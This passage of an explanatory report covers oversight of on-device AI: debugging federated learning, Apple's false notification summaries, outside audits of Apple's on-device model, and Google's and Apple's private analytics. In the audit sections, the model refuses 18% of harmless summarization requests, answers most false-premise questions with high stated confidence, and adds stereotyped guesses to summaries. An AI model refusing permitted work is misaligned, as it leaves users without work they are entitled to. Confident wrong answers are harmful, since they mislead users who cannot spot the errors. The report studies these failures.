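In their first experiment, they simulated a keyboard app using posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They planted a bug that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences, so that "Good day" became a single unknown word. An engineer would see the number of unknown words jump but not know why. They then trained a small model to generate unknown words. Before the bug, its most likely outputs were programming terms such as "regex" and "xcode". Afterwards, they included "i have", "i am" and "you can", and the spaces inside these outputs showed that the app was joining separate words.

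The second experiment used a hypothetical banking app that reads handwriting on checks, with a bug that swapped black and white on half of the phones. One image generator was trained on data from the users for whom the app worked best, and another on data from those for whom it worked worst. The images were crude, but the second set clearly included characters with black and white swapped.

The privacy was weaker than the term "differential privacy" might suggest. Epsilon in the keyboard experiment was 9.22, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 10,000. The handwriting simulation had only 3,400 users and an epsilon of about 10 million, which gives practically no protection. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that epsilon would fall to between 1.48 and 2.38 with 2 million users and 1,000 phones per round, but they did not run the system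 at that scale.

The researchers also planted large bugs and knew what to look for. They acknowledge that the method needs more work before it can reveal a bug that affects only a small amount of data. Better generators would help, but the noise would still tend to hide rare faults, as in ENPA. The method also does little against a careful attacker, who can keep the poisoned examples rare.

### What regulators expect

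The Spanish data-protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the European Union's own institutions, addressed these problems in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025). This joint technical briefing does not set out EDPS policy, but it indicates what a developer might have to explain.

The agencies say federated learning improves "accountability and auditability" because organizations can better control who gets access to personal data. That is true of access, but federated learning also makes it harder to establish what went into the model. As the agencies' discussion of data quality shows, nobody can compare one phone's data with another's, check the training data as a whole, or easily judge whether a source is credible.

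They suggest three ways to assess quality:

- The server can ask devices for statistics about their data.
- It can add one device's contribution to the model and see whether the predictions improve.
- It can measure how far training on a device moved the parameters, although the agencies note that experts disagree about whether a large movement is a good sign.

Secure aggregation rules out the second method, and also the third unless each device reports its own measurement. The same conflict appears in their advice on security. They recommend examining the updates from individual devices for statistical anomalies to counter poisoning, but they also recommend secure aggregation, which hides those updates, to protect confidentiality. They list the two measures under separate headings and do not explain how to combine them.

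The agencies want developers to ensure that the model is free of bias and stays that way. They propose monitoring the distribution of data on each device and rebalancing it before training begins. But to find out whether a keyboard works badly for speakers of a minority language, a developer needs to know which phones belong to those speakers, which may itself be sensitive information.

The agencies are clearest that a provider remains responsible under data-protection law when data stays on people's devices. It needs a legal basis for processing the data, and it must be transparent, use no more data than necessary and keep the data secure. It must also assess from the start whether anyone could extract personal information from the updates, and it should not assume that they are anonymous. The agencies recognize that phone owners generally lack the expertise to secure their devices against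 attackers, so in practice most of the work falls to the provider.

The protection a provider should give up probably depends on who takes part. A dozen hospitals know one another and have contracts, so they can agree to let a server read their updates, and someone can ask a hospital about an update that looks wrong. A phone maker has millions of participants it cannot question, and their updates may reveal private messages. The phone maker would do better to keep secure aggregation, limit the size of each update and test every new model before release, even though it will rarely find out which phone caused a problem.

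## How are the failures of on-device models found?

Some faults will reach users even if a phone maker tests every model before release. In late 2024, Apple began using a model on the iPhone to condense several notifications from one app into a single line. Some of these summaries were false, and Apple heard about them from the people who saw them.

### Errors on people's screens

T3's *Apple Intelligence feature comes under scrutiny after creating false BBC headline* reports that in November 2024, Apple Intelligence wrongly summarized a New York Times story about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, as "Netanyahu arrested". Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, credits Ken Schwencke with catching the error.

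The better-known error came on December 13, about 48 hours after Apple's AI features launched in the UK, as TechSpot noted. An iPhone merged three BBC alerts into one line, which began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, was alive and under arrest.

The BBC complained, but according to its article *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, after more errors had appeared. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) describes two errors from a single day. Before the final had started, one summary stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. Another stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the story was about a Brazilian player.

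Apple first promised an update to make clear which text was an AI summary. It said it was improving the feature with user feedback and encouraged people to "report a concern", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts*. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, wanted the feature withdrawn. Journalists and social media users had meanwhile found faulty summaries of Sky News and Washington Post stories. In mid-January 2025, about five weeks after the Mangione error, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple kept summaries for other types of apps and put them in italics.

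News summaries came back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and reached the public that September. Users now choose whether to turn them on. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." News was the only category with such a warning, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported more strange news summaries soon after they returned.

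Errors in news summaries are unusually easy to discover. Millions of people knew that Mangione was alive, and the BBC had a reputation to protect. But the BBC could not have found the mistake by checking its own alerts, because the phone generated the summary from the alerts that had accumulated on it. A reader with different alerts may have seen a different summary. Nobody outside Apple could count the phones that displayed the false summary, and Apple may not have known the number either.

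When a model summarizes private messages, only the recipient can notice a mistake. A summary of a family chat might report that an aunt is in the hospital when she was only visiting someone there. The recipient can tap the summary to read the original messages, but has to suspect an error first. Apple removed summaries where publishers had complained but kept them for private messages.

### Testing with thousands of invented texts

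An outsider can test the feature by sending messages to a phone and reading the screen. North Coast Communications (2025) ran 60 controlled tests of Apple's email summaries. In ten of twelve tests, reordering the information in an email changed what the summary included. Identical emails sometimes produced different summaries at different times or on different devices. These tests use the same product that people use, but they are slow, and 60 are too few to measure uncommon failures.

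In September 2025, Apple opened its on-device model to other companies' apps through an interface called the Foundation Models framework (Apple, 2025). Any developer could then write a program that sent the model thousands of texts and saved the results.

The nonprofit AI Forensics built such an app to look for social bias in summaries, and published its results in February as *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes the design. The researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's stated ethnicity. The model summarized every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. It kept the ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

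No user could have discovered this bias from the summaries on their own phone. A summary that mentions a Hispanic man's ethnicity is accurate, and so is one that leaves out a White man's. The bias appears only when somebody compares many summaries of otherwise identical stories.

The largest test used more than 70,000 texts that each contained two people with different jobs, such as a surgeon and a nurse, and a pronoun such as "she" that could refer to either. A faithful summary would leave the pronoun ambiguous. Apple's model assigned it to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. So about 52% of all summaries added a stereotyped guess, and about 25% added a guess that went against the stereotype. The choices closely tracked the share of women in each occupation in the United States, so the model may have been reproducing a pattern in its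 training data. A summary should not add details that the sender left out, even if such guesses might often be right.

AI Forensics also wrote 900 ambiguous scenarios about characteristics such as age, disability, religion and nationality. In one scenario, one of two panelists was unfamiliar with the topic, and the text did not specify which. The summary identified the panelist with short stature. Apple's model invented an association like this 15% of the time, and 72% of its inventions were stereotypical. Google's Gemma3-1B, an open-weight model about a third of the size, did so 6% of the time, and 59% of its inventions were stereotypical. Stereotyped inventions therefore appeared in about 11% of cases for Apple's model and 3.5% for Google's. A small model can evidently make fewer of these errors, although it could also avoid them by copying the ambiguous sentence instead of summarizing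 it.

The obvious objection to AI Forensics' research is that people rarely write like the messages in its scenarios. AI Forensics concedes that the scenarios are "synthetic constructions" and not natural notifications. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* considers the reliance on ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw in the research.

Research on other models gives mixed evidence on whether bias tests predict bias in more realistic text. *Bias in Language Models* (2025) compared standard tests, which are based on the next word a model predicts, with longer texts such as bedtime stories and language exercises. The model that did best on the standard tests was no more likely than one chosen at random to be the least biased in the longer texts. But *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026), which analyzed 1.9 billion data points about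 subjects such as politicians, countries and companies, found that synthetic texts reliably reproduced the bias patterns in natural ones.

The AI Forensics tests are less artificial than the standard ones in one important respect, because the model had to write summaries, as it does on real phones. Its tendency to fill gaps with stereotypes probably carries over to real messages with such gaps, though the percentages may differ.

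### Confident answers to impossible questions

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) used the same interface to ask whether a user or a small developer could tell when the model was wrong. In their August 2026 audit, they ran Apple's model of about 3 billion parameters on an ordinary laptop and also tested three open models of similar size.

Apple's model was tested on 110 questions with false premises. Such a question might ask for the population of a city that does not exist, and the right response is to decline or point out the mistake. The model did so for 31% of the questions and answered the other 69% while rating its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Because the sample is small, the true rate of these confident answers could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 77%. On 150 ordinary questions that had answers, the model declined less than 1% of the time.

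The researchers also gave each model 310 harmless texts to summarize, including emails and news stories. Apple's model refused 57 of them, or 18%.

| Result | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers to questions with false premises | 69% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Confident but wrong answers to factual questions | 68% | 66% | 36% | 54% |
| Refusals to summarize harmless texts | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
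| Summaries supported by the source text | 86% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

In the last row, Apple's model has the best score for faithful summaries, counting only the cases where it did not refuse to summarize. However, another AI model judged faithfulness, and no human checked its judgments. The ranking in the other rows is also uncertain, because Apple's interface includes guardrails that screen inputs and outputs, while the open models ran through an online service, probably without an equivalent filter. Turning on Apple's more permissive guardrail setting made practically no difference to the refusals.

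Users can at least see when a model refuses. To find out whether they could also recognize wrong answers, Pandey and colleagues collected 3,019 short answers that Apple's model had given with high confidence, 858 of them right and 2,161 wrong. They then measured 15 features that anyone could see in an answer, such as its length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using only those features.

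The classifier had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.55. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. The model's stated confidence did no better. It averaged almost 99 out of 100, and its AUROC on factual questions was 0.47.

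Pandey and colleagues describe Apple's errors as harder to spot than those of any other model they tested, but their figure for Gemma, 0.54, is slightly lower. Their grader also required factual answers to match a reference answer almost exactly, so it may have marked some correct answers as wrong, which would make correct and incorrect answers look more alike. They tested a classifier rather than people, and someone who knows the subject can recognize a wrong answer whatever its length or tone, while someone reading a summary can open the original. Still, the result is discouraging for users who know nothing about the subject, and it suggests that many errors will go unreported even if users have a button for reporting concerns.

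### Asking five times

Pandey and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. The app runs the same question through the model five times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and compares the final answers. If the answers differ too much, the app withholds the answer. This works because a model tends to give the same answer each time when it has learned a fact, while its guesses tend to vary.

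On 76 questions with false premises, the method cut confident answers from 75% to 3%. On 103 factual questions, it raised accuracy among the answers shown from 43% to 83%, but the app answered only 28% of the questions. Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Factual questions | Asking once | Asking five times |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers shown | 59 | 5 |
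| Answers withheld | 0 | 74 |

The method withheld 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 44 right ones. These counts make its result for false premises less impressive, because a method that withholds most answers will do well on questions that should go unanswered. A developer can choose a less strict threshold to show more answers, but this also lets more errors through.

Five attempts also take about five times the computing, which drains the battery and can delay the answer, although a phone can run some of the attempts together. That may be worthwhile for a question about medicine doses but is hard to justify for every notification. Summaries are harder to compare, since two good summaries of one email can use different words and even pick different details. Repetition would not catch an error that the model makes every time, such as assigning "she" to the nurse in all five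 summaries, because the summaries would agree.

### The tested model and the shipped feature

Both audits tested the model that Apple offers to developers, which may behave differently from the one that summarizes notifications. Apple trains adapters, small sets of additional parameters that each specialize the model for one task. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* lists summarization among the tasks that had adapters in the 2025 model. Developers get the base version by default, according to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation. Pandey and colleagues describe an accountability gap in which Apple publishes results for specialized versions that outsiders cannot test through the interface, while other companies build their apps on the base version.

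The audits are therefore direct evidence about those apps and indirect evidence about Apple's own notifications. The Decoder's headline, that Apple pushes stereotypes to millions of devices, goes further than the tests support. The Mangione and Netanyahu errors show that the shipped feature could invent things in 2024, but they aren't evidence of ethnic or gender bias. An auditor could test Apple's notifications more directly by sending a few hundred of the same texts to real phones as messages, as North Coast Communications did with emails, and checking whether the summaries showed the same pattern.

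The model also changes. Apple lists three versions so far, released with iOS 26.0, 26.4 and 27.0 and the matching Mac software. Pandey and colleagues did not record which version of the system they were running. This matters for the 18% refusal rate because, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, new guardrails in February 2026 reduced the chance of blocking harmless content. Apple may already have fixed part of the problem if the researchers tested the earlier version, but an 18% rate in the later version would mean that many refusals remained after the fix.

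Apple could make it easier to record which model version is running. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a forum thread from June 2026, an Apple engineer confirmed that developers can't pin an app to one model version or query which version is running. An auditor can still record the operating system version and infer the model version from it.

Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, with a new generation of models. Apple reports that its own graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's response on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. This suggests that the model improved overall, but a preference score does not measure whether it still answers impossible questions or guesses at pronouns.

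Pandey and colleagues released their code and questions so that others could repeat the audits. Going back to an old model is harder. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to save the old model's outputs, because Apple includes the older model only during the beta program. To check a disputed result later, an auditor would need those outputs or a device that nobody had updated.

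### From a test result to a rate among users

Outside testing has advantages over complaints. The auditors did not have to read anyone's messages or wait for a victim to notice a mistake, and they could change one word at a time to find out what caused an error. The model also ran on their own machines, so Apple had little opportunity to recognize the test questions and treat them differently. Auditors of a cloud service cannot be as sure that the provider isn't doing this.

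The auditors chose the texts, so their percentages depend on a mix that no real user receives. Suppose the model invents an association in 15% of ambiguous messages, as in the AI Forensics test. If one message in 20 is ambiguous, a million summaries will contain about 7,500 invented associations. If one in 2,000 is, they will contain about 75. The test would report 15% in both cases, and it leaves out any kind of failure that the auditors did not think to test. To choose between the two estimates, somebody would have to measure what happens on phones in ordinary use.

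## How do companies measure on-device AI without reading what users write?

The share of ambiguous messages on people's phones is one of many things that a developer cannot find out in a laboratory. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, give three more examples from their work at Google:

- **Drift:** a translation model may get worse because people in one region have started using new slang.
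- **Hidden bias:** an image classifier may be less accurate in lighting that is common in certain parts of the world.
- **Real error rates:** people may ignore a suggested reply that is technically correct but socially awkward.

A developer could write a test for any of these, but only after finding out that the slang, the lighting or the awkwardness was a problem.

Google uses federated analytics to look for problems in on-device AI. This method computes statistics over data held on many devices and releases only the combined result. In older versions, users could not inspect what the server did with their phones' reports. In 2025 Google began running the server's analysis inside hardware-isolated trusted execution environments (TEEs), which it calls confidential federated analytics.

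### Missing words in a keyboard

Google first used the method in Gboard, its phone keyboard, to find common words that the dictionary lacked. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how each phone encrypts and uploads a list of unknown words its owner has typed. A program in a TEE counts the words, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only words whose noisy counts are above a threshold. Nobody has to guess the words in advance, and a word that only a few people type, such as an unusual surname, should stay hidden.

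The program found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Google's previous method took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. Privacy also improved, as epsilon fell from 10 per phone per day to ln(3), or about 1.1, per phone per week. An epsilon of 10 allows one phone's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, while ln(3) allows a factor of 3.

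The two figures are not quite comparable, though. Under the old method, each phone added noise before uploading anything, so the weak guarantee held even if Google looked at individual reports. The new program adds noise at the end, inside the TEE, so the stronger guarantee holds only if the TEE works as intended.

### A voice memo becomes a statistic

Recorder, an app for Google's Pixel phones, transcribes and summarizes recordings. Its developers wanted to know what people use it for, such as reminders or business meetings, but counting transcripts by topic requires reading them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the transcripts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

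Suppose someone records a reminder to call an insurance office, including a policy number and a phone number. The transcript goes through these steps:

1. The phone may select the transcript for upload if its owner has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone".
2. The phone checks the key service, a program in a TEE that manages the encryption keys. Attestation identifies the program, and the phone confirms that the same program appears in a public log that nobody can secretly alter. Google therefore cannot give one phone a special version without leaving a record.
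3. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use.
4. Google's server passes the encrypted file to a program in another TEE. The key service releases the decryption key only if attestation shows that this program is on the list.
5. Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 4B reads the transcript and assigns it a category, such as "reminder". The software then resets the model so that nothing carries over to the next transcript.
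6. The system counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise, and releases the totals to Google.

Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* illustrates the last step with an "alien encounter" category, which the system withholds because too few people have recorded one. Withholding rare categories matters because the model may invent a label that would itself identify someone.

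Google reports an epsilon of 1 for the Recorder statistics, which allows one user's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 2.7. However, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) that the system protects each upload separately. If a phone contributed three uploads to one result, its owner's total epsilon would be 3, which allows a factor of up to about 20. The developer has to schedule uploads so that each user gets the stated protection.

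The system's totals are much more accurate than ENPA's because it adds noise once, to the total, whereas under ENPA every phone added its own. If each transcript counts toward one category, the standard method at an epsilon of 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, regardless of the number of phones. Under ENPA, the standard deviation was 18 for a million phones, enough to hide a fault that affected only ten of them. With a standard deviation of 1.4, a count of ten would stand out, provided that the fault was one of the categories fixed in advance.

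But Google would probably still miss the fault. According to Tandon, the system processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, so a fault that affects ten in a million would turn up about once in a full batch. The model also makes mistakes. If it wrongly reported the fault in one out of every 1,000 transcripts (an assumed rate), it would add about 100 false cases to the one real case.

Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a model in the TEE could also judge whether Recorder's summaries are accurate. This would come closer to measuring the real error rate than any laboratory test, because the model would compare real summaries with real transcripts. But so far Google has published only the topics of recordings, not an error rate, and Tandon's 2026 presentation still lists detailed rating as future work. A small model may also be a poor judge, since Gemma 3 4B's own summaries were often rated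 unfaithful in the audit by Pandey and colleagues.

A larger model would probably judge better, but Google's production systems run the analysis only on ordinary processors, where limited memory and speed make models above 20 billion parameters difficult to use. Google plans to add Nvidia's H100 chips and its own AI chips, which would also have to keep the data confidential.

### What outsiders can check

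Google has published the code that matters for privacy, so anyone can compile it and compare the result with the public log. This lets outsiders confirm that only approved programs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) can read the transcripts, and that those programs add the promised noise before releasing anything.

The access policy does not specify what the model must look for. Cheu and colleagues explain that Google supplies the prompt and the model's parameters while the system is running, and that the privacy guarantee does not depend on them. Even if an employee wrote a prompt to single out one person, the noise would hide the answer. Developers can therefore change their questions quickly, but outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether Google is counting business meetings or political opinions. They also cannot verify that the system deletes uploads on time.

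The program also adds noise when it calculates its own settings from the data, because a setting could otherwise reveal something about one person. For example, it limits how many categories one upload can affect, and it sets that limit at roughly the 83rd percentile of a sample of the data. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to know whether Alice's upload belongs only to the category "normal" or also to "embarrassing". The attacker mixes her upload with 82 fake ones in a single category and 17 fake ones in both. Alice's upload is then the 83rd of 100, so without noise the limit would be 1 if her upload is only "normal" and 2 if it is also "embarrassing".

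All of these protections rely on the TEE, which can leak information through side channels, such as a program's running time, its pattern of memory use or the length of an encrypted file. A one-hour meeting, for example, produces a longer file than a reminder. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of TEEs exclude side channels from their guarantees and expect software developers to deal with them, although the available defenses are either too specialized or too slow. A later version of the paper calls such TEEs "not a privacy panacea". Most of the team works at Google, and Albert Cheu also co-wrote the paper on the Recorder system.

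Physical attacks are another weakness. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers broke the confidentiality of encrypted data by attaching equipment to a server's memory. AMD does not plan a fix because its TEE technology, which Recorder uses, was not designed to resist physical attacks. The attack requires access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not the data center's owner. This matters because the design is meant to protect users without requiring them to trust Google.

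### Encryption that survives a broken TEE

The design that Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 adds a layer of encryption inside the TEE. Google's earlier secure aggregation used pairwise masks and required phones to stay online for several rounds. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Willow* that if ten phones check in every second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and some of the earliest may have disconnected by then. In the new design, a phone sends one message and can then disconnect.

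Gascón and Raykova do not name their protocol, but they are also co-authors of *Willow*, which works in much the same way. In simplified form, each phone adds a secret key to its value before sending it:

| Phone | Value | Secret key | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| B | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Sum | 10 | 83 | 93 |

In the same message, each phone also sends its secret key, encrypted so that only a committee can decrypt it. The server can add up these encrypted keys without reading them. The committee then helps the server decrypt only the sum of the keys, 83, and the server subtracts this from 93 to get 10. In Google's version, the result also includes noise for differential privacy.

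The committee consists of other phones, each holding part of what is needed to decrypt the data. Bell-Clark and colleagues used 100 members in their experiments and assumed that most of them were honest. A majority colluding with the server could expose individual values. The committee's work does not increase with the length of each phone's report. A report of 100,000 numbers required uploading less than 500 kilobytes and took about 0.4 seconds of the server's time.

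A dishonest server could invent 999 phones, add one real phone, and subtract its made-up values from the total. The encryption does not prevent this, so the real user's privacy depends on the noise in the total.

Someone who broke into the TEE would find only encrypted values and the noisy total. The TEE also offers some protection if the cryptography has a flaw, which is a realistic concern. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) closed a gap in *Willow*'s security proof two years after *Willow* was published. It also made the checking practical for more phones. In *Willow*, the committee's work grows in proportion to the number of phones, whereas in *WillowFold* the committee can check a sum from 8 million phones in under a second.

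The extra protection limits what developers can ask, because a server can add encrypted numbers but a language model cannot read an encrypted transcript. To keep the protection, the phone would have to sort its own transcripts and send only each one's category. Cheu and colleagues rejected that approach for Recorder because models on phones are less capable and the work can slow the phone down. A developer who wants a larger model to answer open-ended questions about people's text must still let the TEE decrypt that text.

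### What Google wants to count in SafetyCore

The first announced use of the new design is SafetyCore, a system service for phones with Android 9 or later. Apps can use it to classify content on the phone. Google Messages, for example, uses it to warn users about images that may contain nudity. When SafetyCore appeared, Google had to deny that the service was scanning people's phones. A spokesperson quoted in The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025) said it classifies specific content only when an app requests it.

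According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, Google receives neither the content being classified nor the results. The May 2026 plan is to collect totals of "metadata indicative of the effectiveness of its tools". Gascón and Raykova say that these totals will help engineers measure the "true positive" rate and adjust the thresholds at which the classifiers react, but they do not list the metadata.

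Google can do this without receiving anyone's images. Its promise about results is harder to reconcile with the plan, because a measure of true positives presumably has to include some information about what the classifier decided. Google could not read any one phone's result, but it would learn the sum of all the results. Users could judge the plan more easily if Google published the exact list.

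It is also unclear how a phone would recognize a true positive. The true positive rate is the share of unwanted images that the classifier catches, so calculating it requires knowing how many the classifier missed, and a missed image produces no warning for the phone to record. If the user opens an image despite a warning, the classifier may have been wrong or the user may have wanted to see the image anyway, and better encryption does not make such signals more reliable.

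### Apple's polls and invented emails

Apple described two methods in April 2025. Both apply only to users who have agreed to share device analytics. In both, the phone adds noise before it sends anything, so users do not have to trust a TEE.

Apple uses one method to find popular requests for Genmoji, the custom emoji that its AI draws from a description. Apple asks randomly chosen phones whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and each phone sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can detect it. Apple uses the results to decide what to test, such as how well the model draws combinations like a dinosaur in a cowboy hat.

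Emails are long and rarely identical, so this method would not work for them. Apple instead generates a large set of artificial emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length. Phones compare these embeddings with a sample of their owners' recent emails and send a noisy vote for the closest match. Apple can create variations of the winners, for example by replacing tennis with soccer, and hold another vote. It can then test email summaries on the artificial emails that best resemble real ones.

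This method partly answers the objection to the AI Forensics study that people rarely write like its test messages. But Apple learns only what people write about, not whether their summaries were right, so it still has to detect errors in its laboratory. The votes are also limited to emails that Apple generated, so an unusual message will count toward whichever artificial email is most similar.

Apple said it would extend the Genmoji method to other features, including Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. It did not give an epsilon for any of them, so nobody outside Apple can tell how strong the promised mathematical guarantee is. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* had given epsilons for earlier features, such as 4 for a Safari feature that predicts whether users want videos to play automatically.

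### A standard that is still a draft

Other developers may eventually use a shared standard based on Prio, the cryptographic system behind ENPA. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on private measurement. IETF's *Minutes interim-2025-ppm-01* (2025) lists ENPA and experiments in the Firefox browser among the uses the group first considered. Federated learning and ad measurement came later.

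*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography, including Prio3, a faster successor to Prio that keeps its secret shares and validity checks. Its companion, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), specifies how phones and two servers exchange messages. As in ENPA, the two servers must not pool their data.

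The working group planned to submit the protocol for approval by December 2023, but in October 2026 the protocol was still on draft 20 and needed further revision. It also depended on the cryptographic specification by Barnes and colleagues, which was on draft 22 in August.

A finished standard would make it easier for a company to hire an independent organization to run one of the servers, without building something as elaborate as ENPA. Geoghegan and colleagues recommend that all participants be able to see the settings of each measurement. The independent organization could then find out roughly what the company was counting and refuse to take part, a check that Google's TEE design lacks.

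### Missing incidents and missing users

None of these methods could have reconstructed the false summary about Luigi Mangione. A total might have shown Apple that many phones had produced similar summaries, but engineers would also have needed the alerts that one of those phones had summarized. Differential privacy hides individual cases, including the one that matters to a person harmed by a single bad summary.

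Developers also have to choose a question that will reveal the failure. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest asking a model whether the user is frustrated. This might reveal that Recorder keeps mislabeling speakers, but it would miss a false summary that the user believes, because that user has no reason to be frustrated yet. Letting the model generate its own categories helps only if the model can detect the problem and the problem affects enough people.

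The people who share data may differ from those who do not. Recorder's statistics cover only Pixel owners who have turned on the setting, and Google also makes analytics optional for other features on those phones. Suppose 20% of users share data and 1% of their summaries are wrong, while the error rate for everyone else is 3%, perhaps because more of them speak a minority language. The developer would measure 1% when the true rate was 2.6%, and collecting more reports from the same kinds of people would not correct the estimate. The Zurich study of SwissCovid probably had a similar problem with its volunteers. Making participation compulsory would remove this bias, but users could no longer choose whether to share data.

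Apple and Google decided what phones could report through ENPA, but the totals went to health authorities, which were accountable to the public for the app. With on-device AI, the company chooses what to measure, receives the results and decides whether to publish them. An outsider who checked every line of Google's code could confirm that Google had learned only totals, but would not know if those totals showed that one summary in fifty was false unless Google published them.

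## Can misuse of a locally run model be detected?

Google's and Apple's totals come from people who have agreed to share data and whose phones run the companies' own software. The companies can use these totals to detect failures, because someone whose phone mislabels a recording has no reason to hide it. But someone who uses a model to write fraudulent emails will turn off data sharing or choose an open-weight model that never had the setting.

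Even if a fraudster contributed, the totals would not identify them, because differential privacy is designed to prevent this. If investigators thought a particular user had a one-in-a-million chance of being a fraudster, then at Recorder's epsilon of 1, that user's upload could raise the investigators' estimate to at most about 2.7 in a million. A total could show how common a kind of misuse was, but only among people who were willing to be counted.

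The comparison with contact tracing fails for misuse because contact tracing apps had willing users. People wanted to know if they had been near someone infected, and infected users lost little by letting their phones warn others, so the designers of decentralized apps could leave the matching to people's phones. Someone misusing a local model wants no record of it, so the data will be missing in the cases where investigators most need them.

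Cloud providers catch some misusers. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups, including state-backed ones from Russia and North Korea, had tried to use GPT-4 to research software vulnerabilities and deceive people. Sokhansanj points out that some local models now exceed what GPT-4 could do at the time, and that the same groups might go unnoticed if they used one. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a legal commentary, notes that a provider cannot access conversations with a local model unless somebody retrieves the device. Police may find the model and some saved text on a seized computer, but they need a suspect before they can seize it.

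### Rules written for the cloud

Sokhansanj argues that AI laws share this blind spot. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those that pose "systemic risk", which is judged partly by whether training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. China requires some providers to file their algorithms with the government and pass security assessments. Both also require labels on AI-generated content. Such rules assume that regulators can identify who is responsible for a model. If somebody outside the EU adapts a regulated model and shares the file, EU regulators may never learn of it. China's internet controls can block a foreign AI service, but they can't stop someone from running a model offline after copying it from a portable drive.

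Private rules have similar limits. Many open models have licenses that forbid uses such as impersonation or misinformation. Developers usually enforce such terms by cutting off the user's access, but they cannot do this when the model runs on the user's own computer. It is also unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, removed a model that someone had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum, but people could still download it elsewhere.

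To enforce rules on local use, authorities would have to monitor personal computers. Sokhansanj considers this impractical and a violation of individual rights, and proposes measures that rely on cooperation instead:

- **Optional safety software:** users would run models inside an "ethical runtime environment" with limits they set themselves. A parent might restrict what a child can ask, and a laboratory might keep an audit log.
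- **Oversight of open projects:** developers and users would watch public code and model repositories for signs of dangerous work.
- **Many centers of authority:** national regulators, standards bodies, professions and online communities would each make rules for their own area and copy what worked elsewhere.
- **Legal safe harbors:** developers who adopted measures such as content labels would get some protection from liability.

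These proposals would mostly help people who already want to behave well. The safety software would stop a model that crossed a limit unless the user gave permission to continue, and a fraudster would give that permission. Watching public repositories is more promising because it can reveal a dangerous model before many people have it, without looking at anyone's private use. But it would miss a model that someone altered at home and never shared.

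Sokhansanj's criticism of existing law is convincing on how people use models, but less convincing on how models are released. Many of the leading open models come from large companies such as Google, Alibaba and Meta, and a government can require a known company to test a model before publishing it.

### How far home computers trail the leading models

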